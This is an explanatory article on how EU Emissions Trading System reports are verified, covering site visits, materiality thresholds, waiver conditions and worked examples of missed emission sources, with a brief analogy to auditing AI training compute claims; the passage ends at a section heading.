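# Mandatory site visits by emissions verifiers, remote visits since COVID-19, and physical checks of AI training compute

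## How emissions reports are verified in the EU

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. It covers power stations, factories and airlines. Each permit, or allowance, stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect, and the EU limits how many it issues. A company that runs an installation in the system, the operator, must hand in (surrender) one allowance for every tonne the installation emits in a calendar year. *Directive 2003/87/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2003), the law that set up the system, bases this duty on the year's total emissions "as verified", so the operator's own figure is not enough.

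The operator works out that figure from its own meters, invoices and laboratory results, and every tonne missing from the report is an allowance it doesn't have to buy or can sell. If an allowance cost 70 euros, an operator that left out 20,000 tonnes would be 1.4 million euros better off. A meter that reads low or a fuel delivery missing from the spreadsheet has the same effect, even if nobody cheated. The EU therefore requires an independent body, the verifier, to check every annual report and normally to visit the site as part of the check. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), the Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR), sets the rules for the check. The Commission amended it in 2020, 2024 and 2025.

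### The parties and the yearly cycle

Verification involves the operator, the verifier and two public bodies. The competent authority is the national regulator, and the national accreditation body licenses verifiers.

The operator starts with a monitoring plan, which lists the installation's emission sources and how it will measure each one. The competent authority must approve the plan. Much of it covers source streams, which are the fuels and materials whose use causes emissions, such as natural gas in a boiler or limestone in a cement kiln. For each source stream, the operator typically multiplies the quantity used by factors for energy and carbon content. The plan specifies which meter measures the quantity and where the factors come from. Airlines follow a parallel set of rules as "aircraft operators".

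The competent authority receives the report with the verifier's opinion, and it may ask to see the verifier's internal files. *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), a non-binding European Commission guide for operators, explains that if the verifier cannot confirm a report as satisfactory, the authority must make its own conservative estimate of the emissions. This is the authority's main leverage over operators, because those with poor records can be billed on its estimate instead of their own figures.

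The operator chooses and pays the verifier, which is usually a private firm. This creates a conflict of interest, and a fair part of the AVR deals with it. The verifier must work in the public interest and with "professional scepticism". It may not share owners or managers with the operator, and it may not verify a report if it helped to write the monitoring plan. A lead auditor who has verified the same installation for five years in a row may not verify it for the next three. These rules probably can't remove the commercial pressure to keep a client happy, which is one reason verifiers are also checked.

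National accreditation bodies oversee the verifiers. They assess each verifier before licensing it and check it every year afterwards. As part of the assessment, assessors accompany the verifier's staff on a site visit to an operator and observe their work without taking part, according to the European Commission's guide. Operators may hire a verifier from another member state, so a weak accreditation body in one country could cause problems in others. Accreditation bodies must pass a peer review before other countries have to accept their certificates.

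The European Commission wanted to keep the regulator's role separate from the verifier's. In the recitals to the original AVR, it describes the approved monitoring plan as the verifier's reference point. The verifier's job is to assess whether the operator has carried out the plan correctly, not to design a better one. But if the verifier discovers that the operator is breaking the EU's monitoring rules, it must include this in its report, even if the competent authority approved the plan.

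Verification follows the calendar year. Operators must submit the verified report for one year by 31 March of the next, and some member states may set an earlier deadline, though not before 28 February. Because complete data for the year exist only from January, most of the final checks happen in the first quarter. The European Commission warns operators about the rush in late February and March, and recommends that the verifier do its first analyses by September of the reporting year, while there is still time to correct any problems. By 15 November the verifier must also tell its accreditation body which verifications it has planned. The site visit has no fixed date, and the verifier makes it at "one or more appropriate times", which can be well before the year ends.

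### From first analysis to opinion

Before accepting a job, the verifier must assess whether it is competent to verify the installation and how much time the work will take. The contract must let it charge for additional time if the operator's data are more complicated or worse than expected. A strictly fixed fee would give the verifier a reason to stop checking when the data need more scrutiny.

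The verification itself begins with a strategic analysis, in which the verifier reads the emissions permit, the monitoring plan with any changes made during the year, the operator's own risk assessment, and last year's verification report if another firm wrote it. From these the verifier learns about the source streams, the measuring equipment and how meter readings become the annual total. The verifier also checks whether the monitoring plan is the latest approved version.

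The verifier then carries out a risk analysis, and most of the later work depends on it. The European Commission distinguishes several kinds of risk. Suppose a clerk at a coal-fired plant copies weighbridge tickets into a spreadsheet by hand, and a colleague compares the spreadsheet with the supplier's invoices each month. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of the coal figure to a serious copying error. Control risk is the possibility that the colleague misses such an error, and detection risk is the possibility that the verifier misses it too. Together, these create verification risk, which is the risk that the verifier gives a wrong opinion on a report that contains a material error.

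EU law defines verification risk as "a function of" inherent, control and detection risk, but gives no formula. By the time the verifier sees the year's data, the operator's staff have already entered them and either checked them or not, so the verifier can only influence detection risk. It can lower that risk by checking more data or using better evidence. A plant with poor internal controls therefore needs a more thorough verification than a well-run plant of the same size.

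The verifier turns this analysis into a verification plan. The plan must contain a programme of activities with their timing, a test plan for the operator's internal controls, and a sampling plan for the data. How much the verifier samples depends on the risks it has identified and each item's contribution to the total.

The verifier then follows the flow of data from the primary source, such as a meter reading, to the figure in the report. It recalculates results and compares the operator's data with outside sources. It looks for gaps, outliers and trends that don't fit, and the operator must explain these with evidence. It also tests whether the internal controls work in practice, since staff may not follow a documented procedure. If the verifier finds an error in a sample, it asks for the cause and decides whether it needs a larger sample.

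As part of the verification, the verifier visits the site to assess measuring devices, interview staff and confirm that the report covers every source of emissions. It can also carry out other data checks there. The steps of a verification are generally not strictly sequential. A discovery during the visit can lead the verifier to revise its risk analysis, draw up a new plan and run further tests.

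Most of the verifier's findings are either misstatements or non-conformities. A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data. A non-conformity is an act or omission contrary to the permit or the approved monitoring plan, such as failing to calibrate a meter on schedule, whether or not it changes the reported total. The operator must correct both once the verifier points them out. If it doesn't do so in time, the verifier must work out how much the uncorrected problems affect the result.

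Before the verifier issues its opinion, an independent reviewer goes through the complete file. The reviewer must be as well qualified as a lead auditor and must have taken no part in the work under review. The reviewer checks whether the team followed the rules and whether the evidence is sufficient for the opinion. The verifier may not outsource this review, though it may outsource some other activities.

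The verifier gives one of four opinions. It can find the report satisfactory, or find that it contains material misstatements that the operator did not correct. It can also state that the scope of the verification was too limited, for example because data were missing, or that non-conformities left too little clarity to reach a conclusion. If the opinion is anything other than satisfactory, the regulator makes a conservative estimate of the operator's emissions.

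The verifier must reach reasonable assurance before giving a satisfactory opinion. The AVR defines this as a "high but not absolute" level of assurance, expressed positively, which in auditing means the verifier states that the report is free from material misstatement. Stating only that nothing wrong had come to its attention would be a weaker claim, because an auditor who had barely looked could truthfully say the same.

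### How large an error counts

A misstatement is material if, alone or together with others, it exceeds a set share of the reported total (the materiality level) or could affect how the competent authority treats the report. Measurement uncertainty within the limits that the monitoring rules permit doesn't count as a misstatement.

The materiality level depends on the size of the installation. Article 19 of the companion rules on monitoring, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), defines the size classes. Category A installations emit up to 50,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, category B installations emit more than 50,000 and up to 500,000 tonnes, and category C installations emit more than 500,000 tonnes. Under Article 23 of the AVR, the materiality level is 5% of total reported emissions for categories A and B, and 2% for category C. For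 aircraft operators, the level is 5% if they emit up to 500,000 tonnes of fossil CO2 a year and 2% if they emit more.

For example, a category B installation that reports 400,000 tonnes has a materiality threshold of 20,000 tonnes. If the verifier finds that the operator left out a boiler that emitted 12,000 tonnes and used a wrong carbon factor that understated emissions by another 9,000 tonnes, neither error is material alone, but together they total 21,000 tonnes. If the operator does not correct them, the verifier cannot find the report satisfactory.

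At 500,000 tonnes, the 5% threshold allows 25,000 tonnes of error, while the 2% threshold for an installation just above that line allows only about 10,000. A category C installation's threshold reaches 20,000 tonnes only when it reports a million tonnes of emissions. The stricter percentage for large installations makes sense if the aim is to protect the accuracy of the total across the whole system, because an error at one large plant can distort that total as much as errors at dozens of small ones.

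The operator must correct every misstatement that the verifier communicates to it, whatever its size, so these percentages are not an allowance for under-reporting. The verifier may also treat an error below the threshold as material if its nature and circumstances justify that, so a small deliberate omission could plausibly cause a report to fail verification when a larger honest mistake would not. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) added two kinds of report to the system, on companies' climate-neutrality targets and on aviation's non-CO2 warming effects. It set a 5% threshold for each and left the existing thresholds for emissions reports unchanged.

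### Physical visit, virtual visit and waiver

Verification can involve a physical site visit, a virtual site visit, or a waiver of the visit. In a physical visit, the verifier's staff are present at the installation. In a virtual visit, they carry out the visit remotely, using video, online interviews and access to data. Under a waiver, the verifier makes neither kind of visit for that reporting period and bases its opinion on documents and data it can access remotely.

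The European Commission's guide states that "a virtual site visit is not a waive of site visit", although the verifier stays at its own desk in both cases. During a virtual visit, the verifier must still interview people and examine equipment, which a waiver does not require. The legal grounds also differ. For an installation, a waiver depends mainly on how simple or remote the site is, whereas a virtual visit requires an extraordinary obstacle to travel, and the verifier must still visit the site in person afterwards. The verifier's report must give the dates of any visits, the names of those who made them, and the reasons for any virtual visit or waiver.

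For aircraft operators, "site" means the places where the airline manages its monitoring and stores the data, typically offices. Visiting in person therefore differs less from reviewing the same files remotely than it does at a steelworks.

The same choice arises for an auditor of a training compute claim, a developer's statement of how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it used to train an AI model. The auditor also starts from records that the interested party produced, and must decide whether to visit the data center, inspect it remotely or rely on the records alone.

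## What a verifier does on site and why documents are not enough

A verifier has read most of the file before it visits an installation. Article 10 of the AVR requires the operator to supply the papers for the strategic analysis, a description of how data move from the meters to the report, its written procedures and its correspondence with the competent authority. The verifier can ask for anything else it needs, such as fuel slips, spreadsheets and calibration certificates.

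Nearly all of these documents come from the operator, and many depend on the monitoring plan. Staff who write the procedures, build the spreadsheet and fill in the report usually start from the plan's list of emission sources, so a source missing from that list will probably be missing from their work too. The documents can then be consistent with each other even though they omit a source that exists at the plant.

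The wording of the AVR may reflect this problem. Article 16, on data checks, requires the verifier to check that sources are complete "as described in the monitoring plan". Article 21, on site visits, also requires the verifier to assess completeness, but without those words. The difference in drafting may mean little, but comparing the report with the plan can only show whether the operator left out a listed source. The verifier needs other evidence to tell whether the list itself is complete.

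### The tasks on site

Under Article 21, the verifier must use the visit to assess how measuring devices and monitoring systems operate, interview people, assess the installation's boundaries, and check that no source streams or emission sources have been left out. An emission source is the part of the plant that releases the gas, such as a boiler or a kiln. The verifier must also decide whether it needs to visit other places.

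A verifier needs both documents and a site visit to check a meter. A calibration certificate shows that the meter with a given serial number was accurate when a technician tested it. It doesn't show that this meter is the one in the pipe, that someone installed it properly, or that staff read the right display. At the plant, the verifier can compare serial numbers, check the meter's operating conditions, and trace a reading from the display to the logbook. The verifier still needs the certificate because a meter that reads 5% low looks like any other meter.

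The European Commission's *EU ETS Inspections* (2022), a non-binding guide for national regulators, recommends a "walk through test" that would also suit a verifier. The inspector picks one major source stream and follows it from the measuring instrument through the calibration records, sampling, the laboratory and the computer system to the annual report. This can reveal a break between two steps whose documents each look fine.

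Interviews can reveal controls that exist only on paper. Suppose a procedure requires a second employee to compare each month's fuel figures with the invoices, and the file contains twelve signed sheets. When the verifier asks her how she does the check, the verifier may learn that she signs without seeing the invoices, or that nobody did the check while she was on leave and a colleague filled in the sheets afterwards. The signed sheets would not show either problem. Staff may also mention things the verifier had no reason to ask about, such as a meter that failed for two weeks in spring.

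The boundary of the installation determines which emissions the operator has to report. A factory might take steam from a boiler house that the site plan shows as a neighbour's property. If the boiler house actually belongs to the installation, the operator has left out its emissions. An up-to-date permit and site plan could reveal this, but a plan drawn before the latest construction work won't show what the operator added. On site, the verifier can follow the pipes and ask who runs the equipment at the other end.

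Some operators also submit separate reports on their production and use of heat, because these determine how many free allowances they receive. For these reports, the verifier must also assess on site the plant's technical connections and the boundaries of its "sub-installations", the parts of the plant whose data are reported separately. An operator could gain by overstating its activity in these reports, so the verifier has to look for overstatement as well as understatement.

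To check completeness, the verifier compares the equipment listed in the plan with what is on site. This can reveal a boiler, flare or emergency generator that nobody added to the plan. The operator's documents are the weakest evidence of completeness, for the reasons above.

Whether the verifier visits other places depends on its risk analysis. In many companies, the plant sends its readings to headquarters, where someone combines them, applies the carbon factors and fills in the report. That person might use last year's factor or overwrite a formula. Documents are a much better substitute for a visit to headquarters than for a visit to the plant, because the verifier can find most such errors from its own desk by recalculating the total from the original readings. Visiting headquarters is more useful for seeing who can change the figures and whether anyone checks the changes, but it normally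 can't replace a visit to the plant. In its guide to inspections, the European Commission takes the "site" of an installation to be the place where the installation stands, and suggests that for offshore platforms it may be relevant to inspect both the platform and the company's offices.

Article 21(2) obliges the operator to give the verifier access to its sites and contains no exceptions. The verifier can't force its way into a building, but an operator that kept it out would risk not getting a satisfactory opinion, because the verifier would have no evidence about what was inside. According to the European Commission's guide for operators, the contract must also give the accreditation body's assessors access.

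### A boiler missing from the monitoring plan

A hypothetical food factory reports 80,000 tonnes of emissions for the year. This puts it in category B, so its materiality level is 5%, or 4,000 tonnes. Its monitoring plan lists two large gas boilers that share one gas meter. Two years ago, the factory installed a smaller boiler for a new production line, with its own gas connection. The production department pays the bills for it, and nobody told the colleague who looks after the monitoring plan. The new boiler emits 5,000 tonnes a year.

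A verifier working only from documents adds up the monthly readings of the listed meter and compares them with the supplier's invoices for that meter. It checks the carbon factor, repeats the calculation and gets 80,000 tonnes. The permit, the plan and the operator's risk assessment all list the same two boilers. The documents all agree, but the report omits 5,000 tonnes, which is enough by itself to exceed the 4,000-tonne threshold. At 70 euros per allowance, the operator would surrender 350,000 euros less in allowances than it owes.

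A verifier who walks through the plant with the plan's list, counting chimneys and following gas pipes, has a good chance of noticing the boiler. Natural gas releases about 56 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule of energy, so 5,000 tonnes corresponds to a boiler of roughly 3 megawatts that runs almost all year. A boiler of that size is several metres long and has its own chimney.

The documents might have revealed the boiler. If the verifier had asked for the company's complete gas accounts instead of the invoices for the listed meter, it would have found a second supply contract. It might also have noticed that production had grown while emissions had not. But a 6% discrepancy is easy to explain away in a factory that changes its products from year to year. The European Commission pointed out in 2012 guidance for an earlier version of the AVR that not all installations have a clear relationship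 between energy use, emissions and production. I expect document checks to find a missing source mainly where the verifier already suspects one.

The example also depends on how the gas reaches the new boiler. If it came through the main meter, the readings would already include the boiler's fuel, so the total would be right even though the monitoring plan was out of date.

Once the verifier finds the boiler, the operator has to correct the report and submit the change to the competent authority. For a major new source, the European Commission advises that the verifier in principle wait until the authority has approved the revised plan before continuing. In this case, the gas invoices show the missing quantity. If nobody had measured the fuel, the operator would need to estimate it, and the verifier would check that the method did not understate the emissions.

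### A meter that staff read differently from the plan

A second installation also reports 80,000 tonnes, of which 60,000 come from a waste gas that the plant produces and burns itself. One display on the gas meter shows the volume that passes through the pipe, and another shows that volume converted to standard pressure and temperature. Because the gas in the pipe is under pressure, each cubic metre contains 8% more gas than a cubic metre at standard conditions. The plan requires staff to record the converted volume, but they have recorded the unconverted volume since the meter was installed.

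The true emissions from this gas are 64,800 tonnes, so the report is 4,800 tonnes too low, again above the 4,000-tonne threshold. The meter is accurate and its certificate is valid. The logbook, the spreadsheet and the report all contain the same figures, and because staff have always made the same mistake, there is no sudden change in the trend. A verifier standing at the meter can compare the day's logbook entry with both displays and see which one the staff used.

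If the plant bought the gas from a supplier, the invoices would probably show a gap of about 8%, and the verifier could find the mistake without leaving its office. Documents are much more useful when they contain a second measurement that the operator didn't make.

A similar problem arises when a technician replaces a broken meter and the file still contains the old meter's certificate. The European Commission suggests, in a sample checklist in its guide to inspections, comparing three random gas invoices with the spreadsheet and then the meter's identification number with the real meter. An inspector can check the invoices anywhere, but someone has to look at the meter to check its number. For fuel oil, the Commission suggests comparing five consecutive delivery slips with the tank readings and daily production records.

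### What a visit can miss

Both examples favour the site visit because the error is still there when the verifier arrives. An emissions report covers twelve months, but the verifier sees the plant for only a small part of that time, or for none of it if the visit takes place the following February. A rented boiler that ran from January to March of the reporting year may have left the site long before the visit. For the time it was not on site, the verifier has to rely on rental invoices, maintenance logs and people's memories.

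Article 21 sets no minimum length for a visit. The verifier decides how much time the whole verification needs, based on factors such as the complexity of the installation, the materiality level and the quality of the operator's data systems. A visit probably takes between a few hours and a few days. The European Commission warns regulators' inspectors that they usually won't have time to check everything, and a verifier at a large refinery is unlikely to have enough time either.

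The verifier therefore relies on samples. Suppose a plant has 60 meters and the verifier picks 12 at random to inspect. If one meter is faulty, the verifier has a 20% chance of picking it. If three are faulty, the chance of picking at least one is only about 50%. In practice, the verifier would do better by starting with the meters that account for most of the emissions, so the errors it misses should tend to be small. But sampling won't reveal even a large source if it is missing from the records the verifier samples from.

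The operator also normally knows when the verifier is coming. OPRED (2020), the UK regulator for offshore oil and gas, referred to "pre-arranged visits" in its position on verifiers' trips offshore during the pandemic. Notice is useful because the verifier needs the right staff to be present and may need an escort or safety training. It does little harm if the operator has made an honest mistake, because people don't hide an error they don't know about, but it matters more with deliberate fraud. An operator could tell staff to read the correct display that day, or shut down a small unit and describe it as disused, though it would have more trouble hiding a 3-megawatt boiler. A visit is therefore better at finding mistakes than at catching deliberate fraud, although it makes some kinds of fraud harder.

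### Inspections by the regulator

The competent authority can also send its own inspectors to an installation. EU law requires annual verification but not these inspections, which the European Commission describes as best practice. The Commission also notes that the European Court of Auditors has called on member states to use them more.

The Commission lists four reasons for an inspection. The authority may want to see the plant before it approves a monitoring plan, or check later that the approved plan still matches the plant. It may have doubts about a particular report. Or it may need to work out the emissions itself because the operator has failed to submit a verified report. In that case, inspectors may have to read the meters themselves, have the operator recalibrate them, or take fuel samples for analysis.

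An inspector has more freedom than a verifier in choosing what to look at. The verifier must cover its whole plan to give an opinion on the whole report, while an inspector who finds a problem with one source stream can spend the rest of the day on it. Inspectors may also arrive unannounced, though a member state may need to give them a legal right of entry first. The operator chooses the verifier but not the inspector. The Commission acknowledges that some verifications may be superficial or too lenient, for example because the fee was unrealistically low, and gives this as a reason for authorities to do some checks themselves.

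But inspectors visit far less often. The Commission gives the example of a country that has 150 installations and can carry out 40 inspections a year. The 20 installations with the highest risk are inspected every two years, the 60 with medium risk every four years, and the 70 with the lowest risk every eight years. This leaves six or seven inspections a year for responding to specific problems.

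The Commission advises authorities to use verification reports when deciding which installations to inspect, and to concentrate on those with a negative opinion, comments from the verifier, or a verifier they don't trust. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but a verifier's mistake can also make an inspection less likely. If the verifier misses the food factory's third boiler and issues a satisfactory opinion without comments, the factory looks like a low priority. To partly remedy this, the Commission advises authorities to choose some low-risk installations at random and to aim to inspect every installation at least once over several years. In its example, a low-risk factory could still wait eight years, by which time the boiler would have emitted 40,000 unreported tonnes.

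## When a site visit may be waived

Like the inspector, the verifier doesn't have to visit every year. Articles 31 to 33 of the European Commission's AVR allow it to waive the visit at some installations and airlines, but it must still reach reasonable assurance without going to the site.

### How the decision is made

The verifier makes the first decision on whether to waive a site visit. It may decide not to visit if it has completed its risk analysis, confirmed that it can access all relevant data remotely, and checked that the installation meets one of the conditions in Article 32. If it decides not to visit, it must tell the operator without undue delay. An operator that meets every condition still has no right to a waiver, because the verifier can always insist on a visit.

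The operator then applies to the competent authority to approve the verifier's decision to waive the visit. The authority considers the outcome of the risk analysis, the information on remote access, and evidence that the installation meets a condition for a waiver and that none of the compulsory-visit cases below applies. If it refuses, the verifier must visit the site. Applying in February is risky because the verifier may then have to fit in a visit at its busiest time of year.

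"Installations with low emissions", which emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year, don't need this approval. The other requirements still apply, but the verifier alone judges whether the installation meets them. The authority may not learn of the waiver until it receives the verification report, which must give the reasons for it. A verification without travel is presumably cheaper, so a verifier that wants to keep a client has some incentive to judge these requirements leniently.

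Article 4 of the AVR provides a partial safeguard. A verifier that conforms to the recognised auditing standards is generally presumed to comply with the AVR as well, but the European Commission excluded Articles 31 and 32 from that presumption. Following the standards therefore doesn't by itself show that a waiver was justified. If the gas invoices don't match the report, the verifier may need to visit even if the authority has approved the waiver.

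### When the verifier must always visit

Article 31 rules out a waiver in these cases:

- The verifier is checking the operator's emissions report or annual activity level report for the first time. The activity level report is the yearly update on production and heat use.
- The verifier has not visited in either of the two preceding reporting periods.
- The operator made significant changes to the monitoring plan during the reporting period.
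- The verifier is checking a baseline data report or a new entrant data report, which authorities use to set free allowances in the first place.

The two-period rule requires at least one visit in every three reporting periods. A verifier that visits for 2024 may waive the visits for 2025 and 2026, but must return for 2027. The time between visits can be longer than three years, because the verifier could make the 2024 visit in October 2024 and the 2027 visit in February 2028.

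These rules apply to the verifying firm, not to the individual auditor. An operator that hires a new firm gets a visit in the first year, so one that changes firms every year never gets a waiver. But if the firm stays and only the lead auditor changes, Article 31 does not require a visit for that reason, so the new lead auditor could take responsibility for an opinion on a plant she has never seen.

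The rule on changes differs slightly between the two kinds of report. For an emissions report, a visit is required if the monitoring plan has changed significantly. For an activity level report, a visit is required if the installation has changed significantly in a way that requires a significant change to the "monitoring methodology plan", the equivalent plan for free-allocation data. If an operator installs new equipment that should change both plans but forgets to update either, Article 31, read literally, requires a visit for the activity level report but not for the emissions report. In practice, a verifier that doesn't know about the equipment won't visit for either report. If the operator has only changed a default value, such as a standard carbon factor, the verifier can still waive the visit.

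### The conditions an installation must meet

For an emissions report, an installation needs to meet only one of the conditions in Article 32. One condition covers category A and B installations that burn only natural gas, apart from streams small enough to count as "de minimis" under the monitoring rules. A legally regulated fiscal meter (the kind used for billing or tax) must measure the gas accurately enough to meet the operator's monitoring requirements.

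The factors that convert gas into emissions must also come from outside the company. The 2018 text of Article 32, *Conditions for not carrying out site visits*, allowed only default values. Since the 2024 amendment, the gas transporter may instead determine the factors with its own online analysers, provided that the law also regulates those analysers and the operator doesn't process the results.

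Another condition covers category A and B installations that burn a single fuel of another kind, such as heating oil, again ignoring de minimis streams. The fuel must produce no process emissions, meaning CO2 released by a chemical reaction other than burning, as when limestone is heated in a kiln. The operator must determine the quantity of fuel from a fiscal meter or solely from invoices, adjusted for changes in stock, and use only default factors. Liquid and gaseous fuels may go through a storage tank, but a solid fuel must go straight into the furnace.

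The competent authority must also have allowed the single-fuel installation to use a simplified monitoring plan, which may rule out this waiver in many countries. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) reports that only eight countries allowed such plans for installations in 2020: Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, France, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Lithuania and the Netherlands. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)740* (2020) listed the same eight for 2019. If this hasn't changed, an oil-fired plant emitting 40,000 tonnes a year could get a waiver on this ground in Belgium but not in Poland.

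Low-emission installations must meet the same requirements for fuel, metering and factors, but they don't need a simplified plan. An oil-fired plant in Poland that emits 20,000 tonnes could therefore qualify without the authority's approval.

For a visit to an unmanned site to be waived, the site must send its data automatically and directly to another location, where the operator processes, manages and stores all the data. One person must be responsible for all data management and recording. The operator or a laboratory must already have inspected the meters on site, and the operator must provide a signed document or date-stamped photographs showing that neither the metering nor the operation has changed since that inspection.

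The condition for remote or inaccessible sites, particularly offshore installations, requires the same inspection and evidence. These sites may have a crew, and more than one person may be responsible for the data. However, the data must be highly centralised, transmitted directly, and subject to good quality assurance where they are received.

The last two conditions have no size limit, so a large offshore platform in category C can qualify, although a gas-fired power station on land with the same emissions cannot. The table combines these rules with figures from the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), which reports 8,704 installations in 2024.

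| Size of installation | Number in 2024 | Possible grounds for a waiver | Authority's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions (under 25,000 tonnes) | 4,872 | Natural gas, single fuel, unmanned site, remote site | Not needed |
| Rest of category A (up to 50,000 tonnes) | 1,314 | Natural gas, single fuel with simplified plan, unmanned site, remote site | Needed |
| Category B (up to 500,000 tonnes) | 1,951 | Natural gas, single fuel with simplified plan, unmanned site, remote site | Needed |
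| Category C (over 500,000 tonnes) | 567 | Unmanned site, remote site | Needed |

### Activity level reports and small airlines

Extra conditions apply to activity level reports because a verifier can learn very little about production from a gas bill. Unless the site is unmanned or remote, the installation must meet the natural gas, single-fuel or low-emission condition, and its production data must also be simple to check.

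If an installation has only one sub-installation, and its free allowances depend on a product benchmark (a standard number of allowances per tonne of product), the operator must provide evidence that financial auditors have evaluated the production data. If there are two sub-installations, the smaller one must account for less than 5% of the free allowances, and the verifier must have enough data to check how the operator split the figures between them. The financial audit is also required if the larger one has a product benchmark. An installation with only heat or district heating sub-installations can qualify without a financial audit if the verifier can check any split.

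A factory with one gas meter and three product lines could qualify for a waiver on its emissions report but not on its activity level report. The verifier would still have to visit, and could check the boilers on the same trip.

Article 33 has a much shorter procedure for aircraft operators that use "simplified tools" to determine their fuel consumption. The verifier may skip the visit if it concludes from its risk analysis that it can access all relevant data remotely. It doesn't need the authority's approval, and the compulsory visits in Article 31 don't apply, so the verifier could in principle waive the visit every year. If the tool produces the reported data without any input from the operator, the verifier may also skip most of the detailed data checks, because the operator had no opportunity to introduce errors.

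These tools are meant for small emitters. The European Commission counted 168 small emitters among the 393 aircraft operators in 2024, including 98% of the non-commercial operators, such as owners of private aircraft.

### What makes remote data trustworthy

The requirement for remote access ensures that the verifier can see the data, but not that the data are accurate. The conditions in Article 32 seem to address this in two ways, although this reading is an inference from what they require.

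For natural gas and other single fuels, most of the evidence is outside the operator's control. The gas supplier loses money if the meter reads low, and the operator overpays if it reads high, so each has a reason to complain about errors that favour the other. Metering law adds a check independent of both. When default factors are used, the operator also has no laboratory results to get wrong or choose selectively. The verifier can multiply the invoiced quantity by published factors and compare the result with the operator's report.

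Invoices are slightly weaker evidence for fuels in storage, because they show how much the operator bought rather than how much it burned. Suppose a plant buys 6,000 tonnes of heating oil in a year, and its tank contains 500 tonnes at the start and 300 at the end. The plant has burned 6,200 tonnes. Only the tank readings come from the operator, and they have little effect on the total. If staff misread the closing level by 50 tonnes, the error is 0.8%, and it reverses the next year, when the same reading becomes the opening stock. Even ignoring the closing stock would produce an error of less than 5%. A heap of coal is harder to measure than oil in a tank and may hold months of supply, which is probably why solid fuel in storage doesn't qualify.

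The financial audit in the activity level conditions serves a similar purpose. A company that invents production to get free allowances would also have to explain the missing stock or sales to its financial auditors.

The evidence from unmanned and remote sites depends much more on the operator. Direct transmission prevents copying errors, because nobody retypes the readings. But if a meter reads 5% low, the verifier will receive a figure that is 5% low. The earlier inspection is supposed to rule this out, but the operator may do that inspection itself, and it also supplies the evidence that nothing has changed since.

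Photographs are only partial evidence that a site hasn't changed since the inspection. A dated picture of a meter shows its condition at one moment, if the date is right. To check for changes, the verifier would need to compare it with a picture from the inspection, and would still miss a new generator outside the frame. A signed statement covers more of the site, but its reliability depends on the person who signs it.

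Requiring one person to handle all the data of an unmanned site reduces misunderstandings when data pass between departments and gives the verifier one person to question. But accountants normally prefer to divide such tasks so that a second employee can notice a mistake or fraud.

Large platforms can therefore get a waiver on weaker evidence than small gas-fired boilers on land, even though their materiality level is 2% instead of 5%. This is probably because platforms are expensive and dangerous to reach. An annual helicopter trip to confirm that a meter hasn't moved may not be worthwhile, even if the verifier would learn more from it than from visiting a boiler house.

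All of the installation waivers also depend on a visit by the same firm within the last two reporting periods, during which the verifier saw the boilers, the meters and the boundary. The verifier then relies on the operator to report significant changes. In a waived year, the verifier mainly uses remote data to update what it learned on site, which may be wrong if the operator has changed the plant without telling anyone.

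### Two installations in the procedure

The food factory with the forgotten boiler could qualify for a waiver, since it is a category B installation that burns only natural gas. Suppose the gas company's fiscal meter serves the two listed boilers and the factory uses default factors. The same firm has verified its reports for some time and visited in year 1. At the start of year 2, the factory installs the third boiler with its own gas connection, and nobody updates the monitoring plan.

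In year 2, the verifier finds one fuel, one regulated meter and a plan that hasn't changed. It can get all the meter's invoices online, and its risk analysis shows little risk. Because the factory is large, it has to apply for the authority's approval to waive the visit. The authority sees the same documents and approves. In year 3, the year 1 visit still falls within the two preceding periods, so the verifier waives the visit again. Over these two years, the factory leaves 10,000 tonnes of emissions out of its reports, worth 700,000 euros at 70 euros per allowance. The verifier has to return in year 4 and will probably see the boiler then.

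If the factory had updated its plan in year 2, the change would normally have triggered a visit. The safeguard only works when operators report changes, and those that forget are the ones that most need a visit. A careful verifier could reduce the risk by asking the gas company to confirm all the connections at the address before agreeing to a waiver, though Article 32 doesn't explicitly require this.

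The plant that burns its own waste gas doesn't qualify for a waiver. It doesn't burn only natural gas. It can't meet the single-fuel condition because a quarter of its emissions come from sources other than the waste gas, which is too much to ignore. No supplier bills it for the waste gas. It is also too big for the low-emission condition, has staff on site, and isn't remote. The verifier therefore has to visit every year, which gives it a chance to catch the misread display.

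If the same meter were on an offshore platform, however, the plant might get a waiver. The system could send the unconverted gas volume directly to headquarters every day. The meter would pass inspection because it is accurate, and the photographs would correctly show that nobody had altered it, but the report would still be 4,800 tonnes too low.

### How often verifiers waive visits

The European Commission's recent statistics don't show how many site visits verifiers waive. Its data for 2024 include the numbers of accredited verifiers, complaints about them and rejected emissions reports in each country, but not the number of waivers. The Commission's *Technical information* (2024), which covers 2023, doesn't give that number either, nor do the verification sections of the reports on 2019 and 2020. Authorities should be able to count waivers, since verifiers must state in every verification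 report whether they waived a visit.

In 2024, 8,137 installations were in categories A and B. If all of them qualified for a waiver and verifiers visited each one only every third year, they would waive about 5,400 visits a year. The real figure is surely much lower, because many installations burn several fuels, have process emissions or do their own laboratory analysis.

Low-emission installations, which can get a waiver without the authority's approval, made up 57% of all installations in 2019 and 56% in 2024. Even if all 4,872 of them had each emitted the full 25,000 tonnes in 2024, they would have accounted for less than 12% of the 1.03 billion tonnes from all installations. Letting verifiers decide alone at these sites could spare authorities thousands of applications while putting a fairly small share of total emissions at risk.

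Authorities can still question a waiver after they receive the report, but some check reports more closely than others. Of the 27 countries that gave the European Commission figures for 2024, 21 compared every installation's emissions report with its monitoring plan. Austria did so for 20% of reports, Belgium for 7% and Sweden for 5%. That year, 18 countries listed on-site inspections of installations among their compliance measures. In the others, a waived visit may mean that nobody from outside the company checks the meters on site that year.

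## How virtual visits were authorised during the pandemic

The waiver conditions depend on features of the installation, such as its fuel, size or location. None covers a steelworks that the verifier can't enter because of a stay-at-home order. When the first COVID-19 lockdowns began in March 2020, the AVR had no provision for visiting such a plant by video.

### Verification of the 2019 reports

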